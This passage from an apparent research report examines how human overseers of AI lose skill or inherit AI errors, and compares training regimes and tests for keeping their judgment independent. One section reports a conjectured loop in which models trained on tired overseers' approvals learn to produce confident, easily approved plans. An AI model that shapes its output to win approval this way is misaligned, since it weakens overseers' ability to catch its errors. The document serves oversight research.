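In chess, *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) found that players who had received more AI feedback on their games used, as a group, a narrower range of openings. This correlation alone doesn't show that the feedback caused the narrowing. In Go, any narrowing may have little to do with AI. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026), a review, reports that the variety of openings peaked in the early 1980s, and that the disruption from AI looks modest and short-lived compared with changes over four centuries of recorded games. Players were already forming fewer and larger groups before the AI programs arrived.

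These studies can't show whether Go players took on the programs' mistakes, which is the most important question for oversight. Shin and colleagues used KataGo, a superhuman program, to judge people who had learned from similar programs. If the programs share a blind spot and players have picked it up, KataGo would rate the resulting moves as good. The same problem arises when the AI that trained the candidates also writes the answer key for their exam. In Go, a bad habit eventually loses games if some opponent knows how to exploit it, a safeguard that much professional work lacks.

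### When overseers' approvals train the AI

Overseers can also pass mistakes back to the AI. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how this could become a cycle. An alert overseer examines an agent's plan and may reject it, but one who is tired or has lost touch with the work approves it because it reads well. If the developer counts approvals from both as successes and trains the next model on them, the model may learn to produce confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Such output gives overseers less reason to think, so their judgment weakens further. This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever training rewards approval and approval no longer reliably indicates sound work.

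Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential", and their paper is an argument based on other people's research. The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others:

| Step | What researchers have measured | What remains conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Working with an AI makes people worse at catching its errors | Vicente and colleagues found this for one kind of error, straight after a short session | Whether months of overseeing real agents have the same effect |
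| Weakened overseers approve more faulty work | People accept wrong verdicts while an AI is present, and programmers report tiring of approvals | How many more faults get through as overseers weaken |
| Developers train models on those approvals | Training on human ratings is standard practice | How much training relies on approvals from everyday use of agents |
| Training favours output that is easy to approve | The classifier in Glickman and Sharot exaggerated a bias in human answers, and research that Mitchell and colleagues cite found that users prefer models that flatter them | Whether agents learn to write plans that tired people will approve |
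| That output weakens overseers further | People's own answers drifted towards those of the biased classifier | Whether easily approved plans have this effect on professionals |

The face experiment comes closest to showing the whole loop, since a bias went from people to a model and then to other people. But it used a small image classifier and snap judgments about faces, and it followed the bias through only one cycle.

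Developers could also weaken the loop by relying less on human approval. Mitchell and colleagues note that training increasingly uses feedback from AI models instead. That would reduce the influence of all human overseers, whether tired or alert.

Their account is mainly about overseers who are tired, inattentive or out of practice. Inherited errors would make the loop harder to break. A tired overseer can rest, look again and notice the fault, but one who has learned the AI's mistake can study the case at length and still approve the wrong answer. If a developer then trains the next model on her approval, the AI's mistake will enter the training data as a human judgment.

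## Training regimes that could keep overseers independent

An overseer's training has to keep her from learning the AI's mistakes or correct the ones she does learn. Her employer can change when she uses the AI, what it shows her, what else she learns from, and how often she works without it. The table compares seven ways of doing this.

| Regime | Effect on weak skill | Effect on inherited error | Main cost |
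|---|---|---|---|
| Learn without AI to a set standard, then add it | Addresses it directly | Delays it, but may not prevent it | Slow work for months or years |
| Alternate assisted and unassisted work | Keeps trainees practising | Little, unless someone checks the unassisted work against the truth | Lower output on unassisted days |
| Regular unaided practice for qualified people | Slows the loss of skill | Little, for the same reason | Experts' time |
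| Judge first, then see the AI's answer | Gives some practice | Reduces copying, but not mistakes already learned | Extra time and annoyance |
| Hints, evidence or contrasting explanations, with help that fades | Helps if the learner does the work | Depends on whether the hints rest on a checked solution | Special tools |
| Practice on known AI failures, with the truth revealed | Trains people to check | Addresses it directly, for known failures | Collecting checked cases |
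| Different tools, teachers and materials, or a reserve group without AI | Little | Makes it less likely that every overseer shares a mistake | Parallel training and a slower reserve |

The entries on inherited error are mostly inferences from experiments designed to answer other questions. None of the seven regimes appears to have been tested for error correlation, since existing trials measure how accurate people are or how often they accept wrong advice. *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education* (Cottingham, 2026) quotes Laurah Turner, an associate dean at the University of Cincinnati College of Medicine, as saying that the research comparing such approaches "hasn't actually been done yet".

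### Learning without AI first

Nan Liu, who teaches at Duke-NUS Medical School in Singapore, wants medical students to show that they can reason independently before they use AI as a clinical tool. They would then practise finding and correcting its errors, and later learn when to rely on it. Turner's college instead uses AI in courses from the first year. Turner has seen signs that AI helps students when using it requires effort and harms them when it replaces their effort, but describes some of this evidence as anecdotal.

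Waiting should prevent never-skilling, because trainees have to do the work themselves, but it is less clear that it prevents inherited error. Vicente and colleagues tested medical students who had just applied the correct rule successfully, and many of them still adopted a faulty AI's mistake. The students had practised for minutes, while a radiologist trains for years, so the result doesn't show how much practice would be enough. But an employer can't assume that a qualification earned without AI still guarantees that a person's errors are independent of the AI's after five years of working with it.

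Training to a set standard is better than training for a fixed period, since people learn at different speeds. Someone other than the learner has to judge whether the standard has been met. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 157 first-year medical students working with simulated patients, in which at least 95% overestimated their own performance. The examiners also need an answer key that didn't come from the AI.

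Tsim and colleagues object to phases that apply to a whole year group, because learners decide task by task whether to use AI. A trainee may be ready to use AI for routine chest X-rays but not for head scans. Hospitals could set a standard for each kind of task, though this would require more exams.

### Alternating work with and without the tool

Trainees could instead use AI from the start but do part of their work without it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating people between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose that the software that distributes work should sometimes give people tasks it would otherwise give to an AI, purely to maintain their skills. Junior staff would get tasks at the edge of their ability, with templates and partial drafts from an AI that gradually withdraws this help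 as they prove proficient. Experts would have to explain their judgments in writing or list ways a decision might go wrong. The paper does not test these ideas.

Doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study alternated between working with and without the AI tool, though nobody had organised the days without it as training. If the tool caused the decline in their detection rate, working without it some of the time isn't enough to maintain skill. Doctors may also need to find out what they missed.

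A trainee who has learned from the AI to ignore certain bleeds will also keep ignoring them on unassisted days, unless a later scan or an operation shows her what she missed.

Training programmes should also assign cases to assisted and unassisted days at random. If staff save the hard cases for days when the tool is available, trainees will practise without it only on easy ones.

### What pilots forgot

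Qualified people may need unaided practice too, and the most detailed evidence about what they should practise comes from aviation. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots flew with the autopilot, then by hand with a display that showed them how to steer, then by hand without that display. In other parts of the test, they had to navigate without the flight computer and recognise instrument failures after the researchers had secretly switched off the automatic warnings.

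The pilots had mostly kept their ability to read instruments and handle the controls, although only two of the 16 practised with all the automatic help turned off. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position, deciding on the next step and recognising a failed instrument. When navigating by radio beacons, 15 of the 16 found and reached the first beacon, but the group missed five of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of 4,686 feet.

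This matches a 1971 study that Casner and colleagues describe, in which pilots stopped flying altogether for four months. They kept their hand-eye skills, but their memory for procedures and their ability to recognise abnormal situations got significantly worse.

Roughly every two minutes, Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Their thoughts had wandered from the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, 12% when they steered by hand with the display, and 7% when they steered by hand without the display. Pilots' performance on the thinking tasks was related to how much their minds wandered when they used automation. People who supervise actively may therefore keep more of their skill, although the pilots who did better on these tasks may just have been more attentive in general.

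According to a US Federal Aviation Administration document, a working group advising the agency concluded from the study that cognitive skills "erode quickly if not practiced". The study doesn't establish how quickly skills erode, because it tested each pilot only once and had no measurements from before the pilots used automation. None of the 16 pilots had recently practised navigating by beacons, so lack of practice is still a likely explanation.

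The results suggest that overseers in other fields should practise the decisions the AI normally makes. A programmer should sometimes trace a failure to its cause or design a change from scratch, but has little need to practise typing code. A radiologist should sometimes search an entire scan that no tool has marked.

The FAA has issued official advice on this concern. Its circular *Flightpath Management* (2022) recommends that airlines identify suitable opportunities for manual flying on normal flights, and says every pilot should be fully capable of flying by hand. It also encourages pilots to occasionally fly entire departures and arrivals by hand. An earlier FAA safety alert asks airlines to cover manual flying in their policies, training and proficiency checks.

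The circular is not binding, and some airlines restrict manual flying. A paper from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, describes a survey in which 62% of respondents in Latin America and the Caribbean said their airline did not allow unrestricted manual flying.

### Deciding before the AI answers

Unlike working without AI, judge-first practice still gives people the AI's help on every case. It is one of several "cognitive forcing" methods, which make people think at the moment of decision. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such methods with 199 people recruited online.

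Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, then replace it with something lower in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. The forcing methods required others to decide before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it.

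| Measure | No AI | AI with an immediate explanation | AI with a forcing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | not applicable | 64% | 48% |

The forcing methods recovered a little under half of the accuracy people lost when the AI misled them. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so an employer who measured only that would have seen no benefit. The three methods did not differ reliably, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer judging first over simply waiting.

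Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that best protected them from the AI's errors. Average trust and preference differed only slightly between the two kinds of AI help, and those differences may have been due to chance, though people found the forcing methods more complex. The more people trusted and liked the system, the worse they did when it was wrong. A company that chose its review software by user satisfaction might therefore choose the version that lets the most errors through.

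The experiment lasted about 15 minutes and didn't test anyone afterwards without AI. It shows that forcing methods reduce automation bias, but not that they build skill or keep people from picking up the AI's errors. In the experiments by Glickman and Sharot, people made their own judgment before seeing the AI's every time and still drifted towards its bias.

Having overseers make their own judgement before seeing the AI's doesn't always produce better decisions. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 doctors diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, those who gave their own first scored 82%, and doctors without AI scored 75%. The gap between 85% and 82% could be due to chance. But doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher than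 those who gave their own first on final diagnoses and next steps, the decisions that would affect a patient most.

The trial also revealed a flaw in the procedure. When doctors went first, they entered their diagnoses into the system before the AI produced its analysis, which was meant to be independent. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's analysis 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, compared with 3% when the AI had. The doctors' entries had apparently influenced the AI. To keep the two judgments separate, the software should produce the AI's answer without access to the doctor's, then hide it until the doctor has decided.

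Clinical teachers can use the same order in conversation. Abdulnour and colleagues propose a method called DEFT-AI (diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and AI recommendation). The supervisor first asks for the trainee's own diagnosis and reasoning, and asks what they put to the AI and whether its answer changed their mind. The two then examine the evidence, and the supervisor gives feedback, teaches what was missing and recommends how to use AI in future. According to *Educational Strategies for Supervision of AI Use*, the method builds on Socratic questioning and an older framework that lacked the AI step.

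DEFT-AI could expose faulty reasoning that a correct final answer would hide. It needs a supervisor who has time to talk and doesn't share the AI's mistakes. In 20 years, many supervisors will themselves have trained with AI, so they may share its mistakes.

### Hints and evidence instead of answers

An AI can also leave the conclusion to the learner. It might ask a trainee radiologist whether both sides of the brain look the same, show her similar scans, or set out the arguments for a bleed and for a harmless calcium deposit. In the Turkish school experiment, a tutor that gave hints prevented the loss that came with ready answers, and seeing evidence without a verdict helped Google DeepMind's fact-checkers. It is less clear whether help should fade on a schedule, but a trainee who will have to work alone needs to practice working alone at some point.

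Correct answers may not teach much by themselves. In *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) contrast two studies of medical learners. In one, students actively worked through cases with AI support under supervision. In the other, expert-verified AI answers brought no benefit. Ong and colleagues suggest that fluent, ready-made answers may leave learners with shallower knowledge.

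Hints can still pass on the AI's mistakes. If the AI misidentifies a dangerous bleed as a calcium deposit, its questions will steer the trainee towards calcium, and she may feel she reached the conclusion herself. In the Turkish experiment, by contrast, teachers designed the hints. Explanations carry a similar risk. Tsim and colleagues cite an experiment in which misleading AI explanations made medical students less accurate than students who got none, and the misled students' confidence stopped matching how often they were right.

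Contrasting explanations show the learner a second possible diagnosis, but if the AI overlooks a diagnosis entirely, neither explanation will include it. Training software should therefore use cases where the correct diagnosis is already known, and base its hints on that diagnosis. For new cases, it would be safer to show the learner original evidence, such as earlier scans, although the AI might still leave out the scan that matters.

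### Practising on the AI's known mistakes

The most direct way to correct an inherited error is to show people cases the AI got wrong and then give them the correct answer. A hospital could use later operations or tests to confirm which scans the tool had misread, then mix those with scans it had read correctly. Trainees would judge each scan and the tool's answer before learning what the patient had. This resembles the middle phase of Liu's plan.

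The research on flawed examples and on warnings gives this idea some indirect support, but no trial of such practice seems to have tested whether it made people's errors less like the AI's.

If half of the practice cases contain AI errors, trainees may learn to dispute the AI too often. Suppose the real tool is wrong on 10 of 100 scans, and a suspicious overseer catches nine of those errors but also disputes 30 of the 90 correct readings. Colleagues would have to recheck 39 scans to find nine mistakes, and might stop taking her objections seriously. Trainees can start with many errors so that they learn to recognise them, but should then practise on cases with a realistic error rate.

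Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors in an agent's output to check whether qualified overseers catch them. An overseer who misses several would get a break, a different task or more training. Planted errors can also reveal whether overseers have inherited the AI's errors, but only if they include mistakes the AI really makes, because errors a trainer invents will reflect what the trainer can think of.

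Practice with planted errors covers only known failures and goes out of date when the developer releases a new model, so the organisation has to keep collecting cases. It also has to stop the planted errors from reaching a patient or a live system.

### Different teachers, and a reserve without AI

An organisation can also accept that some overseers will learn an AI's mistakes, but make sure they don't all learn the same ones. It could train people with different tools, teachers and textbooks, or have a small group train without AI and regularly recheck a sample of the others' decisions.

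The results from the 86 medical students show what such a reserve might add. Those who had used the faulty AI later missed 26% of its errors, and those who had never used it missed 1%. If one person from each group checked every case, at most 1% of the errors would get past both. Two people who had both used the AI could miss up to 26%, if they always missed the same errors. A real task would give the reserve less of an advantage, because some cases are hard for everyone.

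Training groups of overseers with different AI tools is easier, but probably protects their independence less, since models from different developers often make the same mistakes. The groups' teachers and textbooks also overlap. The organisation would have to measure whether the groups' errors differ.

A reserve group has drawbacks beyond the cost of training. Its members work more slowly, may worry about their careers, and learn less about how the AI behaves. They are also useful only if someone investigates when they disagree with the other overseers. A hospital network could share one reserve group among several hospitals, which would reduce the burden on each.

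### Protecting judgment at work

Training won't help much if the job then rewards people for approving quickly. Mitchell and colleagues therefore add workplace safeguards. Software could require explicit verification before an agent takes a consequential action, and display questions such as "What evidence would change your mind?" Employers could limit shifts, enforce breaks, remove output targets, and make sure that whoever approves the work doesn't benefit from its approval.

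Mitchell and colleagues also suggest monitoring how people review. If someone spends less and less time on each case but approves as many as before, their attention may be failing. They acknowledge that this is surveillance, that employers could use the data against staff, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure. For example, an overseer could leave a case open for five minutes without reading it.

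Most of these safeguards address fatigue and automation bias, not inherited error.

### Lost output and patients' interests

How much output an employer loses depends on how it schedules unaided work. Let *u* be the share of working time that people spend without AI and *s* how many times faster they work with it. Compared with using AI all the time,

output = (1 − u) + u/s.

Employers should set aside a fixed amount of time for work without AI, rather than a fixed share of cases. If people work one day in five without AI and are twice as fast with it, output falls to 90% of what it would be with AI every day. If they are ten times as fast, it falls to 82%. However fast the AI makes them, they can't lose more than one day's output in five, which makes the practice easier to defend as AI improves. If they instead did one case in five without AI, a tenfold difference in speed would mean those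 cases took up most of the week, and output would fall to 36%.

Judge-first practice adds little time. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who judged first took about a minute longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance. After the researchers excluded doctors who hadn't followed the procedure, the difference was a minute and a half on cases that took about ten minutes.

In medicine, unaided practice can also harm patients. A trainee who does a colonoscopy without the AI tool may miss an adenoma that the tool would have marked. The patient would bear that risk so that future patients would have better doctors.

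Hospitals can often avoid this choice. A trainee can read a scan alone and then compare her reading with the AI's before anyone acts on it, so the patient benefits from both. In a live colonoscopy, the supervisor could watch a screen with the AI's marks while the trainee watches one without, and point out anything the trainee misses before the camera moves on. Trainees can also practice on old cases and simulators, which put no patient at risk. Where none of this is possible, the hospital faces the same problem as when it lets a resident operate, and it can take the same precautions: choosing suitable cases, supervising closely and getting the patient's consent.

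### Learners who use AI anyway

A rule against AI doesn't ensure that learners work without it. Tsim and colleagues cite a survey in which 85.5% of medical trainees already used AI tools and 97.1% said they had received no formal teaching about them. 凤凰网's *专家警示医学生过度依赖AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises a *Guardian* article by the medical student Simar Bajaj and the surgeon Joseph Sakran. They say that about two-thirds of American doctors use OpenEvidence, a medical chatbot, and want trainees to regularly handle some cases without AI, much as pilots fly by hand.

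Such sessions need supervision. On the maths platform ALEKS, students' results on unsupervised tests rose while their results on supervised ones fell. Trainees will also have less reason to cheat if a poor result leads to more teaching and doesn't count against them.

Trainees can learn an AI's mistakes without using it, because teachers increasingly use AI to write notes, exercises and answer keys. Studying these materials makes trainees in a reserve group less independent of the AI, even if they are scheduled to work without it. Schools could record which materials AI helped to write and keep older textbooks for comparison, though older textbooks contain mistakes too. For the most important cases, schools should base the correct answers on what happened, such as what a surgeon found or which program failed, because a misconception in a textbook or a model can't change that.

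### Which skills to stop teaching

Training would be wasted on skills that nobody needs any more, and Nabil Chehade suggested that this applies to some uses of open surgery. The AAMC's *As AI takes on a bigger role in medical care* (2026) reports that speakers at its annual meeting urged medical schools to change what they teach quickly and to focus on physicians' uniquely human skills.

Mitchell and colleagues consider a related objection, that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people have to authorise while it works. They also argue that agents are improving too fast for people to adapt.

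Tanner reports that Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, told a conference that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable" and asked which skills doctors need to retain. A profession can reasonably drop a skill if people won't need it when the AI fails and it doesn't help them notice the AI's errors. Much routine formatting and calculation would meet both conditions. Pilots of a modern aircraft with several backups may not need to navigate by radio beacon even if the flight computer fails. But when they practise it, they also practise keeping track of where they are, which helps them notice when the computer is wrong. A school that drops such a skill should find another way to teach students to notice errors.

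### What institutions have done

Some institutions have begun to set rules, but none of the rules below requires anyone to show that their errors are independent of an AI's.

In September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States announced bans on students' use of generative AI. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's is a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026). These bans resemble the regime of learning without AI first, but New York's is based on school level rather than on what pupils can do alone. Schools also have little control over pupils' use of AI at home.

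STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, lets authors use AI but checks what they understand. Its program committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each submission for 2027 therefore needs a video in which an author explains the work. This takes far less effort than supervising how people do their research. But an author can rehearse an explanation that an AI wrote, and someone who can explain a correct proof might still overlook a gap in a faulty one.

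Hospitals are also adding safeguards meant to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgment, as Diaz (2026), in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*, reports.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the most far-reaching of these rules. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, overseers of high-risk systems must be able to spot anomalies, interpret and override outputs, and stay alert to automation bias. An overseer who meets these requirements could still share the system's mistakes. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Organisations that start training overseers now could have some of them ready before the duties apply.

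### An illustrative three-year plan

The following illustrative plan combines most of the regimes above to train programmers who will later approve an AI's changes to a payment system. Nobody has tested it, and its numbers are assumptions.

| Year | Ordinary work each week | Practice each week | What the trainee must show before moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 days without AI | Half a day finding faults in old code whose history is known | Finds most serious faults in unfamiliar code, alone |
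| 2 | 3.5 days with AI, one day without | Half a day on real changes by the AI, some of them faulty | Catches the AI's known mistakes, and does at least as well alone as a year earlier |
| 3 | 4.25 days with AI, half a day without | A quarter of a day on newly discovered AI failures | Passes separately for each kind of change she will approve |

In the first year, the trainee writes and repairs small parts of the system. Suppose she writes code that retries a payment when the bank doesn't respond. In a test, the code charges a customer twice because the bank received the first request but its reply was lost. She has to find the cause. Senior programmers review her work, and the faults she studies come from real failures.

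In the second year, she writes down what each change should do and how it might fail before she opens the AI's version. If she gets stuck, the training software can show her logs or ask what happens when a reply goes missing, but it doesn't tell her whether the change is correct. It gives less help as she improves. Once a week, a supervisor discusses one of her decisions with her in a session modeled on DEFT-AI. Her practice cases include AI-written changes that passed the AI's own tests but later caused problems.

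In the third year, she starts approving changes under supervision. The company plants some of the AI's past mistakes among the changes she reviews, in a copy of the system that can't move real money. A second programmer rechecks a random 5% of her approvals without seeing her reasons.

Suppose trainees work three times as fast with AI and produce nothing during practice time. By the formula above, their output would be 30% of a fully assisted trainee's in the first year, 77% in the second and 88% in the third. Over the three years, the company would lose about one year's output per trainee. If AI made trainees ten times as fast, the loss would be about 16 months' output. Most of the loss comes in the first year, so a company that can't afford the whole plan might shorten that year for trainees who reach the standard early.

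The company could randomly choose two of every ten trainees to work without AI for all three years. They would do the second programmer's rechecking, and their results would show how many of the AI's mistakes people miss when they haven't learned from it. If the other eight miss many more, the plan has failed to keep their errors separate from the AI's, even if they score well on ordinary exams.

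## How to test whether an overseer's competence is independent

If a company trains two of every ten overseers without AI, the comparison is useful only if the company checks how the two groups' mistakes differ. The measures employers usually collect don't show these differences.

### Scores that can hide a high miss rate

Suppose an AI is right on 95 of 100 cases and an overseer approves all 100. The finished work is 95% correct and the overseer always agrees with an accurate system, but the overseer misses all five errors, a miss rate of 100%. An employer who counts overrides would notice this overseer, but not one who overrules the AI five times and is wrong each time.

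People can answer more accurately with AI help while catching fewer of the AI's errors. In one condition that Shi and colleagues tested, Google's Gemini split each question into steps, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to people. Committees of three got 64.5% of the questions right with this help and 62.5% without it. But on the questions that Gemini got wrong when working alone, committees got 21.8% right with help and 36.2% without it. People also felt more confident with the help, so asking them how sure they were would not have revealed the problem. The comparison doesn't establish that the help caused the difference.

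Agreement with the AI is no better a measure. When Xu and colleagues showed people an AI's two most likely answers on questions where it was unsure, 77% adopted its suggestion when it was right and 61% did when it was wrong. Exam averages can also mislead, because an error learned from the AI barely lowers the score if few questions cover the areas where the AI is weak.

The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests that EU institutions track the error detection rate (100% minus the miss rate), among other measures. But an institution can calculate this rate only if it knows which of the AI's outputs were wrong, and in ordinary work it usually doesn't.

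### What people retain after practising with AI

In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, Christoph Trattner of the University of Bergen proposes a way to measure what people can do alone after using AI to check factual claims. Everyone first judges some claims without AI. The researchers then randomly assign people to one of four kinds of practice:

- answer-first, where the AI gives its verdict and explanation before people record a judgment
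- evidence-first, where people see evidence and must judge the claim before the AI reveals its verdict
- practice on similar claims without AI
- no extra practice, with an unrelated activity of the same length

Right after practice, people in the two AI groups judge new claims, with the AI randomly switched on for some and off for others. One to two weeks later, everyone judges more new claims without AI. The claims have to be new because people might remember the old answers.

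The first of Trattner's two quantities, the Epistemic Transfer Effect (ETE), compares how well people do later, without AI, after two kinds of practice, *c* and *k*:

ETE(c, k) = E[Y_later(c) − Y_later(k)].

Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and E means the average over people and claims. The second quantity, the Tool-Removal Cost (TRC), compares how well people do with and without the AI straight after practice *c*:

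TRC(c) = E[Y_now(c, AI on) − Y_now(c, AI off)].

The same training can look good on one measure and bad on the other, as these invented scores show:

| Practice | Same day, AI on | Same day, AI off | Ten days later, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-first | 90% | 64% | 62% |
| Evidence-first | 90% | 74% | 70% |
| Without AI | not tested | not tested | 70% |
| No extra practice | not tested | not tested | 60% |

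Answer-first practice has a TRC of 26 percentage points, so the AI helps people who practiced this way a lot while they have it. But their ETE is −8 points compared with practice without AI, and only +2 points compared with no extra practice. Evidence-first practice has a smaller TRC of 16 points, and an ETE of 0 compared with practice without AI.

Neither the ETE nor the TRC shows that anyone lost a skill. If everyone had scored 55% at the start on equally difficult claims, the answer-first group would have improved by 7 points. Its ETE would still be negative because these people learned less than they would have by practising alone. The TRC can rise without any change in people's skill. If a better model raised the answer-first group's assisted score from 90% to 96%, the TRC would go from 26 to 32 points. To show a loss, researchers would have to test the same people before and after on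 equally difficult cases.

Both quantities are group averages, because nobody can go through two kinds of training and start fresh each time. We can therefore use the protocol to evaluate a training programme, but not to certify an individual overseer.

Trattner illustrates the difficulties with a study that randomly assigned 552 American adults to answer-first practice, evidence-first practice or practice with sources but no AI. After a median of eight days, 474 of them returned to judge 16 new health claims. The study detected no advantage for evidence-first practice over answer-first practice, but it was too imprecise to show that they were equivalent. It also couldn't measure the TRC properly because, on the day of practice, people always had the AI for the first four test claims and never for the last four, so tiredness might explain part of the difference between the two sets.

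The AI in this study gave only correct answers, so people could not pick up mistakes from it. Trattner recommends including wrong advice when error detection matters. Even then, the ETE would measure only the difference in how many answers each group got right. If two groups later score the same, the ETE is zero, even if one group repeats the AI's mistakes and the other makes unrelated ones.

### A test for the AI's own errors

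To find that difference, testers need cases the AI is known to have got wrong. Suppose a hospital network wants to know whether radiologists who train with a tool for detecting bleeds adopt its mistakes. The network assembles a test set of scans the tool is confirmed to have misread and scans it read correctly. Before training starts, it randomly assigns trainees to learn with this tool, with another company's tool or with none. Some weeks after their last training session, all the trainees read the test scans alone, without seeing any AI output or knowing which scans the tool got wrong.

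The results might look like this. All figures are invented, and the last column assumes the tool misreads 5% of scans in ordinary work.

| Training | Wrong on scans the tool misread (miss rate) | Wrong on scans the tool read correctly | Overall accuracy in ordinary work |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20% | 10% | 89.5% |
| This tool | 35% | 9% | 89.7% |
| Another tool | 26% | 9% | 90.2% |
| No AI, shorter training | 35% | 25% | 74.5% |

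Radiologists who trained with this tool are slightly more accurate overall than those who trained without AI, but they miss far more of the tool's errors. The comparison group with shorter training has the same high miss rate, but because its members do worse on all scans. The miss rate therefore has to be reported alongside overall accuracy.

Without the group that never used AI, the hospital couldn't tell whether an error was inherited from the AI or caused by a difficult scan. Correlations between errors have the same limitation. Shi and colleagues found correlations of 0.41 between people and AI models and 0.60 between two models, but we can't tell from these figures why the errors overlapped.

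Testers should record people's answers as well as whether each was right, so that two different wrong answers count as a disagreement, as they do in Goel and colleagues' similarity measure.

The hospital should then run a second round with new scans of similar difficulty, this time showing people the tool's answers. Mistakes that appear only in this round suggest automation bias. The second round is also closer to the job, while the first measures how well people read scans without the tool.

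### How many AI errors the test needs

Suppose the hospital wants to be able to tell a miss rate of 20% from one of 35%. It accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of finding a difference this large if it exists. Statisticians call the second figure the power of the test. If p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and p̄ is their average, the number of judgments of AI errors needed in each group is

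n = [1.96√(2p̄(1−p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)².

This comes to about 138 AI errors per group. If the AI errs on 5% of ordinary cases, each group would have to judge about 2,760 cases to see that many errors, or 13,800 if it errs on 1%. Testers therefore have to collect errors in advance or plant them. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 20% versus 25%, takes about 1,100 AI errors per group.

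The formula assumes that every judgment is independent of the others. But if one radiologist has learned to ignore small bleeds in a certain region, she may miss all ten such scans in the test, and the last nine add little information. If each person judges *m* AI errors, the required number of judgments grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ measures how alike one person's judgments are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ten errors per person and ρ at 0.1, the hospital needs 27 people per group instead of 14. The wide spread between participants in one of the tissue experiments implies that ρ was about 0.6, which would raise the number to 89.

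Trattner points out that extra ratings can't fully make up for a shortage of distinct cases, so testing more people on the same few errors doesn't solve the problem either. If all 89 radiologists judge the same ten scans, the hospital learns little about the tool's other mistakes.

Individual results are even less certain. A radiologist who misses four of 20 AI errors has an observed miss rate of 20%, but her true rate could plausibly be from 8% to 42%. A test with only 20 errors can identify very weak overseers, but it can't reliably separate good ones from average ones.

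### Planted threats, cancers and crimes

Several professions already plant test cases in everyday work. Airport screening machines can insert a stored image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag, a method called threat image projection. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (European Commission, 2015) requires that screeners get no warning of an inserted image. After they respond or fail to respond, the machine identifies the inserted image, and it must be able to store each person's results for at least 12 months.

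Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that at many airports, screeners who fall below a minimum detection rate must retrain and pass a test before they return. At the airport they studied, screeners detected 88% of the planted threats. But 51 screeners who examined a sample of 600 images judged that 34% of planted images contained visible flaws or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for images with loose items in a tray and 8% for those with bags. Screeners who learn to spot such flaws could score well without getting better at finding real weapons.

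Planting cases also helps little if nobody studies the results. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that airports' reports on tests of X-ray operators were incomplete every year from 2009 to 2014. The agency responsible had not analysed the results nationally.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. The radiologists had agreed to take part but didn't recognise the planted cases. They missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read all 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12% on average. The two settings differed in other ways, but people in many experiments miss more targets when targets are rare.

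The hospital's test for inherited errors would have the same problem, because it contains far more AI errors than ordinary work does. It can compare groups fairly because they all take the same test, but it will probably understate the share of errors they miss on the job. To measure that share, the hospital would have to plant a few errors at a time among real cases, as Evans and colleagues suggest doing in routine audits of radiologists.

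British breast screening already has much of what is needed to test for error overlap. Everyone who reads screening mammograms in the UK must take part in a scheme called PERFORMS, which offers sets of 60 cases twice a year, typically including many difficult cancers (Chen, James and colleagues, *Symposium Mammographicum 2023*, 2023). Chen, James and colleagues (*British Society of Breast Radiology*, 2019) compared 447 readers' scores with their real screening results. Readers who were good at finding cancers in practice scored higher than those who missed more cancers and raised more false alarms.

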